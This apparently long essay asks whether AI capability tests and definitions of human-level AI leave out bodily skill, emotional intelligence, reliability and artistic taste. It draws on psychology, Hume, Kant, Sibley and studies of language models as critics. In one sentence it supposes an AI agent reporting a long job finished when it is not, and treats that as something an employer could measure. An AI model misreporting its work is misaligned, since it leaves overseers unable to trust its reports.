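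The first half of this has held up better than the second. Robots still struggle to handle ordinary objects, but language models have learned to do advanced mathematics without a body, which counts against the idea that all intelligence rests on bodily skill. It also means that we can infer very little about a machine's manual skill from its ability to reason, which is what the argument requires.

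Animal behaviour is another reason to look beyond written tests. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence*, mention tool use in crows and their relatives, long-distance navigation in migrating birds, and social learning in bees. We call this behaviour intelligent, although none of these animals could answer a question on paper. Shevlin and colleagues call it intelligent because it is flexible, meaning that the animals reach their goals in changing conditions. On that view, an animal's movement shows its intelligence but need not be part of it.

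*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, makes a religious case. It treats intelligence as an essential part of how God created people in his image, and it starts from a view of the human person as a whole. In OLA Ireland's summary, *The Vatican's Stance on AI*, human intelligence is bound up with having a body and relationships, while AI lacks consciousness, moral judgement and depth in its relations with others. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican's newspaper, says more bluntly that AI performs tasks but can't think.

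The claim that machines can't think at all is much stronger than the claim that the tests are incomplete. If that's true, even a perfect score in mathematics is no sign of intelligence, and adding laundry and empathy to the test wouldn't help. Someone who holds this view has no reason to expect any list of tasks to settle whether a machine is intelligent, so the view doesn't help a forecaster decide which tasks to add.

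### Talents and character traits

Many psychologists accept that people differ in all these ways but deny that these are differences in intelligence. Cyril Burt, Raymond Cattell and Louis Thurstone, three leading intelligence researchers of the last century, wrote about athletic, musical and aesthetic abilities long before Gardner did. According to Willingham, the three called these talents or abilities, and Gardner mainly changed the name. Gardner himself is confident that a book called "Seven Talents" would have received less attention.

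Gardner argues that the same word should apply to all of these abilities. If skill at dancing is called a talent, skill at algebra should be called one too. Willingham answers that "intelligence" has always suggested the skills that help at school, and that the first intelligence test was meant to predict success there. Once teachers heard that music was an intelligence, some concluded that a musical child could learn mathematics through songs. Gardner rejects that idea, and Willingham knows of no evidence for it.

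Gardner is right that no fact restricts the word "intelligence" to abilities like algebra, but readers still draw conclusions from the word, as Willingham rightly says. Similarly, people may hear that a machine has "general intelligence" and assume it could run a kitchen. The choice of word matters little for forecasting what machines will do. A machine that can't calm a frightened patient can't do all of a nurse's job, whether the missing ability is called an intelligence, a talent or something else. The dispute matters mostly for definitions that use the word "intelligence" to decide which tasks count.

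Persistence is harder to count as intelligence, because it is a trait (what someone tends to do) rather than an ability (what she can do). A lazy student may be able to solve a problem she hasn't started. Wechsler seems to have been right that drive affects how much people use their abilities, but that alone doesn't make drive an ability.

### What the surveys and tests cover

The claim that surveys and tests measure only reasoning and knowledge is too sweeping. Coverage varies a lot from one to another:

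| Measure | Bodily skill | Emotional and social skill | Persistence and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 39 tasks | Yes, in four tasks | Barely | Not directly |
| AI Impacts' four occupations | Yes, for surgeons and truck drivers | Yes, for surgeons and salespeople | As far as the job needs it |
| HLMI and FAOL | Wherever work needs it | Wherever work needs it | Wherever work needs it |
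| Forecasting Research Institute's endpoint | Mostly not | Wherever non-physical work needs it | Wherever non-physical work needs it |
| *Levels of AGI* | No | Possible, since it sets no fixed list of tests | Possible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Sight and hearing, but no movement | No separate ability | No |

The charge is plainly wrong about the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues included folding laundry and wiring a house, and HLMI covers every task. The 39 tasks are weaker on emotional skills, and the closest is probably providing telephone banking services. In principle HLMI covers these skills too, but it exempts aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage, so respondents can leave out much of the comforting and persuading that people do at work.

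The charge fits better against definitions that cover only cognitive or non-physical tasks, which are fairly recent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If she is right, researchers narrowed the definition partly because machines kept failing at physical tasks, whereas the usual complaint is that people make the definition more demanding as machines improve.

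Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find it mysterious that *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks. The framework favours tasks that evaluators can define and measure, and folding a shirt is no harder to define than writing a good essay. Physical tasks may have been left out because a system could fail at folding a shirt, or at surgery, only for lack of suitable hands. That would justify reporting physical tasks separately, but not ignoring them.

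Other proposals are broader. In 2005, Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman's "modern Turing test" gives a machine $100,000 and asks it to make a million dollars within several months. That requires no manual skill, but the machine would probably need to bargain with people and recover from setbacks. Shevlin and colleagues helped launch the Animal-AI Olympics in 2019. The competition gave software agents time to explore a simulated playground with realistic physics, then tested them on unfamiliar tasks from studies of animals, such as getting round an obstacle to reach a reward.

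A stronger version of the complaint concerns forecasting. Researchers forecast broad endpoints like HLMI, but most of the news about progress comes from written benchmarks. Anyone who expects HLMI sooner because mathematics scores have jumped is using reasoning as a proxy for bodily skill, tact and reliability too. That is reasonable only to the extent that reasoning predicts them.

### The GED

The best-known evidence that cognitive tests may not capture all of general capability concerns American high-school dropouts. Dropouts who pass the General Educational Development (GED) test, which takes about eight hours, get a certificate that is supposed to make them equivalent to ordinary graduates. Almost 500,000 passed in 2008, receiving 12% of the high-school credentials issued that year.

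Heckman and Rubinstein (2001) found in *The Importance of Noncognitive Skills* that GED holders did about as well on achievement tests as high school graduates who hadn't gone on to college. But on average they earned only what other dropouts earned, and if anything slightly less after adjusting for their higher scores.

A simple model shows what this implies. Write a person's wage as

w = a + b × C + c × N

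Here C is the test score, N combines persistence, motivation and reliability, a is a constant, and b and c are positive weights on C and N. GED holders and ordinary graduates have the same C, so any difference between their wages must come from N. GED holders have a higher C than other dropouts but the same wages, so their N must be lower. On this account, GED holders are brighter than other dropouts but less persistent or reliable, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

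The model assumes that nothing else affects wages, but graduates also spent longer in school, and employers may simply prefer a diploma. The character explanation therefore needs support from direct measures of the traits. Later work by Heckman and colleagues provides some, finding that GED holders score lower on noncognitive skills than even the dropouts who never took the certificate. *The GED* (2010), a review of the research, finds that the certificate has minimal value in the labour market and attributes this to deficits in persistence, motivation and reliability.

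*The Effects of Cognitive and Noncognitive Abilities on Labor Market Outcomes* (Heckman, Stixrud and Urzua, 2006) also found that cognitive and noncognitive skills are both needed to explain how people fare at work and how they behave outside it. *Grit*, a set of studies on perseverance and passion for long-term goals, found that people with more grit don't tend to have higher IQs, and that grit helps predict success even after allowing for IQ and conscientiousness. However, grit correlates so highly with conscientiousness that the two may partly be the same trait.

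Test scores still predict how people get on quite well in the population as a whole. Most people who could pass a test of high-school subjects also spent several years attending class, so a pass usually goes with some persistence. GED holders are unusual because they can earn the score without those years. Developers do something similar when they train models on exam questions, and models lack much more of the human experience that usually accompanies a pass. A model's exam score should therefore be at least as poor a guide to its reliability as a GED certificate is to its holder's.

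A machine can be reliable without wanting anything. An employer can count how often an agent abandons a long job, or reports it finished when it isn't, without deciding whether the agent has motives. Reliability may be one of the easier capacities in the table to measure in a machine, if the test jobs are long and tedious enough.

### Which abilities go with reasoning

Gardner originally claimed that his intelligences were independent of each other. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a later chapter he co-wrote with Davis, Christodoulou and others, calls them "relatively autonomous". Even this weaker claim is doubtful for several of them. John Carroll's review of sixty years of data from some 130,000 people found a hierarchy in which narrow skills such as vocabulary belong to broader abilities, and the broader abilities all correlate to some extent through the general factor.

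Visser's *Beyond g* tested Gardner's theory by giving 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability. All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two tests of self-understanding did not. A classification task meant to measure naturalist intelligence was among the tests most closely tied to the general factor, so it apparently measured reasoning instead.

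In a sample of 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The link between reasoning and bodily skill could therefore be real but far too weak to predict how well a particular person can dance.

Emotional intelligence turns out to be closer to reasoning. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, analysed MSCEIT scores together with scores on conventional mental tests. They concluded that emotional intelligence could be one of the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, at about the same level as solving unfamiliar problems or processing images. The MSCEIT was their only test of emotional intelligence and has been much criticised, so the result needed checking. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence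 as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, used different tests on 830 people and found further support for the conclusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the same theory. If psychologists accept MacCann's proposal, a definition of AGI built on that theory should include emotional skill as an eleventh ability, worth about nine points out of 100 if the weights stay equal. This reason for adding emotional skill to AGI tests would come from mainstream psychology and wouldn't depend on Gardner.

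These findings weaken the argument as it applies to people. Emotional understanding correlates with general ability, which is a good reason to call it part of intelligence, but also means that reasoning tests partly predict it. Reasoning tests do miss bodily skill, but a psychologist who identifies intelligence by these correlations therefore has little reason to include it. If a capacity counts as intelligence because it correlates with general ability, the usual tests are unlikely to miss it entirely.

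The difficulty mostly disappears for machines, because abilities that go together in people can occur separately in a machine. Researchers can test whether this is true of reasoning and emotional understanding in today's models.

### Language models on emotional intelligence tests

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%. The human average was 56%, but that figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, not from a side-by-side comparison with the models.

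Published tests may well be in a model's training data, so memory could account for some of the gap. Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test and gave the old and new versions to 467 people across five studies. The two versions were about equally difficult. A system that had only memorised the answers could hardly have written new tests that worked.

Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center found similar results in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024). The models in these studies are all old by now, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

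The models also needed no special training for these tests. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* distinguishes systems built for one emotional task, such as reading faces, from large general models in which emotional skill emerges. The high scores in Schlegel's study are of the second kind. In language models, as in people, skill at written problems about emotions seems to accompany skill at other written problems, so reasoning tests give some indication of how a model will score on emotional ones.

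It is less clear that the scores show emotional intelligence in the full sense, partly because of how test makers decide which answers are right. A question might describe a man whose colleague has taken credit for his idea and offer four things he could do next. Nobody can prove which is best, so test makers have often relied on what most people choose or on a panel of experts. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing is well placed to know what people would approve of. That knowledge is a possible shortcut to a high score, though it is also a large part of what tactful people know.

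Knowing the best response is also different from giving it. Someone may pick the right answer on a test and still shout at a colleague the next day. Psychologists accept this gap in people because ability test scores have some record of predicting how people get along with each other. That record doesn't carry over to chatbots. A chatbot might choose the ideal reply to a grieving friend on a test, then respond to a grieving user with paragraphs of cheerful advice. Written questions also leave out faces, tone of voice and silence, and they describe the situation for the test-taker, although noticing it is often the hard part.

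A better test would have models talk with people over several weeks, without telling them what to watch for, and then check whether those people felt understood and whether their quarrels got better. A high score on that test would be good evidence of the skill.

Some critics would still object that the machine feels nothing. Salovey and Mayer's definition does include monitoring one's own feelings, which a system without feelings can't do. The lack of feeling matters for a job only if it affects the work, but for the Vatican it matters in itself, however well the system scores on tests of behaviour.

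### Choosing what counts as human-level

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace disagreements like this one to the concept of intelligence itself. They call it a *thick* concept, one that both describes something and approves of it. "Healthy" is another example. Two doctors can agree on every fact about a patient but disagree about whether she is healthy, because they differ on which facts matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that anyone who defines human-level AI similarly has to decide which human abilities are worth having in a machine.

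They find such decisions in almost every definition. OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* excludes physical abilities, and because it measures only results, it also excludes consciousness. Most tests examine one system working alone, although people do most difficult things in groups, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested comparing machines with humanity's combined intellect. Many definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching any goal, so a machine that covered the world in paperclips could count as highly intelligent.

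In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that language models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, while accepting that the models were bad at arithmetic and at keeping to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thereby define arithmetic and accuracy as less important, without giving a reason. They also cite the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, who sees human flexibility in washing, getting around the neighbourhood, managing household money and bringing up children, more than in winning at chess or earning a Nobel Prize.

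These choices matter because researchers and investors work towards whatever the definitions reward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare the definitions with university rankings, which began as descriptions of universities and ended up changing how they behave. They also cite a researcher who knew of no grants available in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI.

Capability can still be measured when defining it involves value judgements, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't treat such judgements as a flaw in a definition. Whether a robot can fold a shirt is a matter of fact, and so is whether reasoning scores predict that it can. Deciding whether folding shirts belongs on the list of tasks requires a value judgement. They also overstate the case a little when they describe leaving out physical tasks as ranking the mental above the physical, since a company that sells software may only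 want to know what its software can do. The omission becomes a problem when the company calls the result "human-level".

HLMI covers every task, but its standard is doing the task "better and more cheaply than human workers", which suits paid work. The standard is hard to apply to a father reading to his daughter at bedtime. He charges nothing, and another reader with a better voice might not be an improvement. Respondents therefore still have to decide for themselves whether the bedtime story counts as a task, even though HLMI seems to spare researchers the choice of which tasks to include.

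## Taste and art criticism as things to measure

Taste is the ability to tell better works from worse ones when no rule settles the matter. It seems hard to test because an ability test needs right answers. A teacher can mark 7 × 8 = 54 wrong, but has no answer sheet for a student who prefers the duller of two poems. Still, publishers pay editors to choose between manuscripts and museums pay curators to choose between paintings, so they evidently believe that some people choose better than others. The AI Impacts surveys have no item on taste, and anyone adding one would first have to define a correct answer.

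### Five qualities of a good judge

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume starts with an argument against any test of taste, though he notes that hardly anyone accepts it in practice. The argument is that a belief can be false because it is about something outside the person who holds it, whereas a feeling isn't, so a thousand people can feel differently about one poem without any of them being mistaken. Yet someone who ranked John Ogilby, a poet few people now read, level with Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain.

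Hume looks for the standard in the people who judge. A good judge has five qualities:

- **Strong sense.** She understands how the parts of a work fit together and what the work is for.
- **Delicacy.** She notices small ingredients that others miss.
- **Practice.** She has spent a long time with that particular art.
- **Comparison.** She knows many works, good and bad, to set this one against.
- **Freedom from prejudice.** She can put aside her friendships, her rivalries and the habits of her own time.

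The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such people, who are rare.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them, but when the barrel is empty, there is a key on a leather thong at the bottom.

With the key, a test designer could check whether the tasters were right without asking anyone's opinion. The story also shows the risk of scoring judges only by how well they agree. The two men named different faults, so they would have looked unreliable by that measure, although both were right.

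Few works of art contain anything like the key at the bottom of Hume's wine barrel, which confirmed what the tasters had said. The scores then have to come from the joint verdict of good judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* points out that the definition is circular if good works are the ones that good judges admire and good judges are the people who admire good works. An examiner can break the circle by choosing judges for Hume's five qualities, but then has to decide whether a judge's responses are delicate enough and whether she has compared the right works. Hume calls these questions of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. That is plausible for practice, which an examiner can count in years, but less plausible for delicacy unless there is something like the key to check a judge's responses against.

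Even good judges would sometimes disagree. Hume thinks some differences are blameless because they come from temperament or from the customs of an age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some scholars read him as describing ideal judges who never differ, but others dispute this. An examiner who accepts blameless differences should drop the items that divide good judges, or accept either answer. This leaves mostly easy comparisons, such as Milton against Ogilby.

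### Why votes and rules don't settle it

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, denies that a judgement of taste is a cognitive judgement. He means that it rests on the judge's own pleasure or displeasure in the object, not on a concept that the object fits. This is a stronger claim than that reasoning tests aren't designed to measure taste.

Kant thinks that a judgement of taste is based on a feeling, like the liking for wine, but that the person making it also claims to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains that a person who enjoys a sweet wine doesn't think people who dislike it are mistaken, but if she loves Shakespeare's sonnets, she thinks someone who gets nothing from them is missing something.

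According to Kant, nobody can prove a judgment of taste. If a play bores someone, a hundred people praising it may make him doubt himself, but they can't show him that he is wrong. Rules from famous critics can't either, just as a guest who likes every ingredient in a dish still has to taste it to judge it. Kant also says that the whole public may have false taste, so a test that used public opinion as its answer key could mark a correct judgment wrong.

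A test can show that someone's verdicts on art match other people's, but not that those verdicts come from taste. For Kant, a person makes a judgement of taste only when they look at a particular tulip and enjoy it, whereas "All tulips are beautiful" is a generalisation from past judgements. A model that predicts, from millions of earlier reactions, that people will admire a picture is doing something closer to making such a generalisation.

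In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley argued that nobody could write a marking scheme for taste in advance. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a painting has pale colours and kneeling figures, but it takes taste to see that it is graceful or lacks balance. A painting's grace depends on its colours and lines, but no description of them is enough to guarantee that it is graceful.

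As we learn that a woman can master facts, follow complicated instructions and solve chess problems, we reach a point where we can't deny that she is intelligent. But we can always deny that a pale, slim, gently curving vase is delicate, because an insipid vase can have the same features. A colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Sibley accepts only negative conditions for aesthetic terms. For example, a painting made entirely of pale pastels can't be garish.

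If he is right, the correct answers have to come from people with taste who have looked at the works, and the test-takers need to see the works too, not just read descriptions of them. He also separates whether a picture is graceful from whether it is good, so a test of noticing aesthetic qualities doesn't measure the ability to rank works.

Sibley imagines a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. The man collects rules of thumb, guesses intelligently and often says the right thing. But a slight change in the object could ruin his calculations, and even when he is right he "has not seen, but guessed". This description nearly fits a model trained on other people's verdicts. To test such a model, an examiner could change a work slightly, in a way that matters to a good judge, and see whether the model's verdict changes as it should. Sibley's argument doesn't show that a model must fail,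 since a model can learn patterns that nobody could state as rules.

### Tests of taste

Psychologists were building such tests decades before Sibley wrote. Norman Meier and Carl Seashore, at the University of Iowa, published an art judgement test in 1929, and Meier's 1940 revision has 100 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture reproduces a respected work and the other shows the same work with one feature altered, such as the position of a figure. The test-taker is told which feature differs and picks the better version.

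Meier knew which picture he had altered, so he could score each answer as right or wrong. But his method assumes that every alteration makes the work worse, even though artists themselves move figures around until late in the process. A person who remembers the original can also answer correctly without exercising any taste.

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist in London, instead scored people against a group's average ranking. In a study published in 1940, he had a small group of people rank several sets of pictures and objects. People who came close to the group's average order on one set tended to do so on the others. He concluded that there was a general factor of aesthetic judgement, which he called T and identified with good taste.

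The result is interesting because people could easily have agreed with the group about portraits and disagreed with it about statues. But T measures closeness to the average, so people whose taste differs from the group's get low scores even if their taste is better. Kant had already rejected a "collection of votes" as the basis of taste.

The *Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test*, which Eysenck and others introduced in 1979, combines the two methods. The German painter Karl Otto Götz drew pairs of abstract designs and put a fault into one design in each pair. Eight artists all had to agree on which design was better before a pair went into the test. Test-takers choose the more harmonious design, regardless of which one they like. Using abstract designs also reduces the advantage of people who have visited many museums.

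This makes the answers easier to defend but the ability being tested much narrower. Harmony is only one merit in art, and much twentieth-century art deliberately avoids it. Someone could score perfectly on Götz's designs and still be unable to tell which of two novels is better.

Eysenck believed that taste in this sense was largely independent of intelligence. In 2017 Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme published a 25-item revision of the test, with items chosen to measure a single ability more reliably. A year later, they and Pınar Çelik re-examined Eysenck's claim by pooling earlier studies of tests of visual taste, and found an average correlation of about 0.30 with intelligence.

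A correlation of 0.30 means that intelligence scores account for about 9% of the variation in taste scores. Taste tests contain a lot of random error, which hides part of any real connection. If a taste test had a reliability of 0.6 (the share of the variation in its scores that isn't random error) and an intelligence test one of 0.9, the correlation between the underlying abilities would be

0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.41

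Even so, that is below the correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 typically found between two mental tests before any correction. Hume would have expected a stronger link, at least among people with experience of an art. He thought that a sensible person with such experience could nearly always judge its beauty, and that good taste was rarely found without a sound understanding. In people, then, an intelligence test gives some indication of taste but would be a poor basis for choosing an editor.

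Other psychologists object to scoring taste against correct answers. In 2020 Guido Corradi, Marcos Nadal and colleagues proposed redefining aesthetic sensitivity as how strongly a feature such as symmetry, complexity or curvature affects what a person likes. Under this definition, a person who loves complicated patterns and one who hates them can both be highly sensitive to complexity, and neither has given a wrong answer. Myszkowski and his colleagues defended the older idea that taste is an ability in reply.

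Corradi's measure avoids the question of who decides what is good, and it is probably the better one for describing how people differ. But a publisher couldn't use it to choose which of two editors to hire. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine can judge art has to treat taste as an ability, and so has to defend some source of correct answers, such as an artist's original, a crowd or a panel of experts.

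### A critique that passes for an expert's

Writing is the easiest part of a critic's work to test in a language model. Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, built a critic from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a summary of Noël Carroll's theory of criticism, short accounts of fifteen other theories and 532 captions for paintings. For Carroll, a critic describes, classifies, interprets and analyses a work to evaluate it. The model first wrote a long critique covering each of Carroll's steps, then condensed it into three paragraphs.

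The human critiques came from Smarthistory, a website where art experts write for students. Arita and colleagues had the same kind of model remove from these texts whatever a viewer couldn't infer from the picture, including the artist's name and the date, and arrange the rest in three paragraphs. They also checked the model's own critiques for obvious factual errors, asked for a new critique when they found any, and dropped an artwork after three failures.

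In October 2024, 60 visitors to a science festival in Japan compared two critiques of each of five works and guessed which one a person had written. They were right 51.4% of the time. For four of the five works, their accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance.

The fifth item, on Goya's portrait of the family of Carlos IV, paired a one-line remark by the model with a famous joke, often credited to the French writer Théophile Gautier, that the picture shows the corner grocer after a lottery win. Most visitors took the joke for a machine's misreading of the painting. Without this item, visitors were right in 56.3% of about 229 answers. By a rough calculation, that is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they may have been slightly able to tell the model's writing from a person's.

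Arita and colleagues count the model as having passed because it fooled more than 30% of people, a threshold they take from Turing. That threshold is very low for a choice between two options, since visitors guessing at random would be fooled half the time. The visitors also weren't critics, and the editing removed much of what an expert adds, such as what the painter was reacting to and what was new about the picture.

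The study shows that a carefully prompted model, already an old one, could write short critiques that an interested public couldn't reliably distinguish from an expert's edited ones. When visitors gave their reasons, they mentioned knowledge and content more than twice as often as language, so they weren't judging by superficial style alone. In about a quarter of all answers, they preferred the critique they believed was the machine's.

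Arita and colleagues did not check whether the model could tell a good painting from a bad one. All five works were on a website for art students, so a critic could have praised them all with little risk of being wrong. They follow Carroll in treating evaluation as the point of criticism, but their test would give the same result if every evaluation were empty praise, however well written.

It is also hard to be sure that the model was working from the picture, because a model may have been trained on a lot of writing about a painting it fails to name. The team dropped works that GPT-4o could identify by both title and artist, but Goya's portrait, one of his best-known paintings, stayed in the set.

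### Picking the better work

Researchers test whether a model can rank works by showing it two and comparing its choice with people's. Most of the evidence concerns writing. In *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had experienced writers assess short stories, some by professionals and some by language models. When language models made the same assessments, none of the models' answers correlated positively with the experts'.

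In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu collected 4,729 judgements about which of two passages is better written. Leading models that were good at reasoning did barely better than chance. A specialised model that the team trained on judgements of writing chose correctly 74% of the time. In a separate trial, experienced writers preferred the passages it selected about two-thirds of the time.

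Reasoning ability clearly failed to predict taste here, at least in the models of early 2025. The 74% is harder to interpret because some of the pairs set a professional's writing against a machine's, and a model could get those right by recognising machine-made prose without knowing what makes a passage good. Comparing two passages by good writers would be a fairer and presumably harder test.

*LitBench* (2025) used pairs of stories from a Reddit forum and treated the story with more votes as the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the ready-made models, agreed with the voters 73% of the time, and models trained for the purpose reached 78%. Models thus seem better at predicting what forum readers enjoy than what professionals admire, although the pairs are too different for a direct comparison.

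Researchers studying images have mostly compared models with ordinary viewers. In a 2025 study of pictures redrawn in the style of other artworks, Ruixiang Jiang and Changwen Chen found that models tended to invent features when asked for a general opinion. The models agreed more with people when the researchers split the question into smaller, more concrete ones.

The models in these studies are all out of date, and current ones may be much better at choosing between stories. But their advanced mathematics and fluent criticism would not be evidence of this, because the older models could already write about stories far better than they could choose between them.

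### How much agreement is possible

Whether a score of 74% or a correlation of 0.55 is low depends on how much the judges agree with each other.

Suppose many critics score the same large set of works, and the scores of any two critics correlate at 0.3. A simple model treats each score as

x = s + e

- **x** is one critic's score for a work.
- **s** is the judgement that critics share.
- **e** is everything particular to that critic, from lifelong preferences to a headache on the day.

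If e is unrelated from one critic to the next, the correlation between two critics, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from s. A machine that knew s perfectly would correlate with a single critic at

√r = √0.3 ≈ 0.55

No predictor of the shared judgement can do better than this, because the rest of the critic's score has nothing to do with that judgement. Averaging several critics cancels out much of what is particular to each. With n critics, the perfect predictor's correlation with their average is

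√[n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)]

For ten critics that is √(3 / 3.7), or about 0.90.

| Critics in the panel | Perfect predictor of the shared judgement | One more typical critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The right-hand column gives the human standard. A machine that correlated at 0.6 with a panel of ten would be far from perfect, but it would predict the panel better than a typical critic from outside it. A perfect predictor would correlate at 0.55 with single critics, who correlate at only 0.30 with each other. A machine could therefore appear to be the best critic simply because it had no preferences of its own.

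The same limits apply to choices between pairs. If scores follow a normal curve, two critics whose scores correlate at 0.3 will choose the same work from a random pair about 60% of the time. The perfect predictor will match one critic's choice about 68% of the time and the choice of a panel of ten about 86% of the time. So a figure like 74% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people decided each answer and how different the two works were.

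The ceiling of 0.55 applies only to the shared judgement. Suppose a critic scores the same works again a year later, and her two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. Half of the consistent variance in her scores then comes from her personal preferences. If a machine learned those preferences as well as the shared judgement, its scores could correlate with hers at up to √0.6, or about 0.77. It would be an excellent guide to what she will enjoy, but no better as a critic for anyone else.

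Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that critics share. If all ten give higher ratings to famous names, that bias becomes part of s, and the perfect predictor will reproduce it.

### Finding merit before others do

Many critics mocked the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874. A test that measured taste by agreement with those critics would have given an excellent score to a machine that predicted their judgments perfectly, and a low score to the few people who saw what was good in the paintings.

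To credit judgments that hold up over time, a test has to compare today's verdicts with a later standard. Hume thought time helped provide that standard, since envy and fashion fade and Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London after two thousand years. An examiner can't wait that long, but could ask a machine and a group of critics to rank a thousand first novels this year, then seal the rankings and open them in twenty years.

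Such a test would have to allow for many wrong picks. Suppose ten of the thousand novels still have readers after twenty years. If a critic picks fifty novels and five of them are among those ten, 90% of her picks are wrong. She has still done ten times better than chance, because fifty novels picked at random would include only 0.5 of the ten on average.

Old works would give a faster answer, but a model trained on modern art history already has information about which ones became famous. Researchers would have to train a model only on material from before the works became famous, and check that the training data contains nothing later.

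But a work can survive for reasons other than merit. Hume observed that each new admirer of a writer converts others, so an early champion may help cause the success she seemed to foresee. This is one reason to seal the lists, particularly for a machine that millions of people consult. Fashion also affects which works last. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste* notes that American architects admired Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie style in 1940 but had dropped it for the International Style by 1950. They are unlikely to have exhausted what was good in Prairie houses in ten years, so a critic who foresaw the change would have been good at predicting fashion, which is not quite the same as having taste.

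### What a threshold would have to state

A survey item on art criticism might describe a panel of ten experienced fiction critics who rank fifty unpublished short stories. It would ask when AI will produce a ranking at least as close to the panel's average as the median critic outside the panel does. Nobody would know who wrote the stories.

"Critics" is too vague a comparison group, because Hume requires practice in a particular art, and a good judge of epic poems may know nothing about buildings. The public would be easier for AI to match than professionals, if the results on stories are any guide.

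Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal restaurant critic who tastes each dish blind several times, without knowing where it came from or that it is a repeat. If her scores for one dish vary as much as her scores for different dishes, she should lose her job. Such a critic could find out that a family restaurant makes a better steak than a famous one. The same procedure would work for stories, and giving critics some stories more than once would show how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistency.

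Judges also shouldn't know which verdicts or works come from a machine, because a judge who is looking for signs of humanness is no longer comparing the works. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* that people look for these signs in AI output, and tend to define the human as whatever is not algorithmic.

The game designer Frank Lantz objects to this sort of blinding in a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He thinks a work's meaning can't be separated from the situation in which it was made and the earlier works it responds to. He is surely right about some works, since a reader who has never heard of the Soviet Union will miss most of *Animal Farm*. But people can also judge a work by its label instead of their own response to it. For example, a museum visitor who is moved by a statue may decide he never was after reading that it was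 mass-produced in Ohio in the 1990s.

An examiner can run the test twice, once without labels and once with the critics and the machine given the same accurate background. The difference between the results would show how much the labels matter, but not whether they helped the critics understand the works better or merely impressed them.

The test should use works that are unfamiliar to the model, because it can repeat any reviews that are in its training data. Checking whether it recognises the title, as Arita's team did, is not enough to rule this out. Newly written, unpublished works are safer, though they limit the test to present-day art. Including slightly altered versions, as in Meier's pairs, would add the check that Sibley's argument suggests.

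A test item for taste has to define success, because writing a critique, ranking works and recognizing merit early are different skills. It should also specify which kind of merit is being judged. Astral Codex Ten lists eight things that people conflate under "taste", including sensory pleasure, novelty, skill with established patterns, political point and the power to change a person. A technically perfect imitation of a Monet might score high for pleasure and near zero for novelty, so two critics who rank it differently may only be judging different kinds of merit.

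Critiques need their own criterion, and sounding like an expert is a poor one. Sibley describes critics as people who get others to see what they have seen, by pointing and talking. Researchers could test whether a model can do this by giving one group of viewers the model's critique of a picture and another group an expert's, then comparing how well each group can tell the picture from a subtly spoiled copy.

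As with chess, a specialised machine might pass the ranking test. In Chakrabarty's 2025 study, the best judge of writing was a model trained for that task.

### Whether a critic has to feel anything

Many people would reject all of these tests for machines because they think only someone who has experienced a work can criticise it. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called a version of this idea the *acquaintance principle*. According to this principle, we can learn from a friend that a painting is large, but we have to see it ourselves to judge that it is beautiful.

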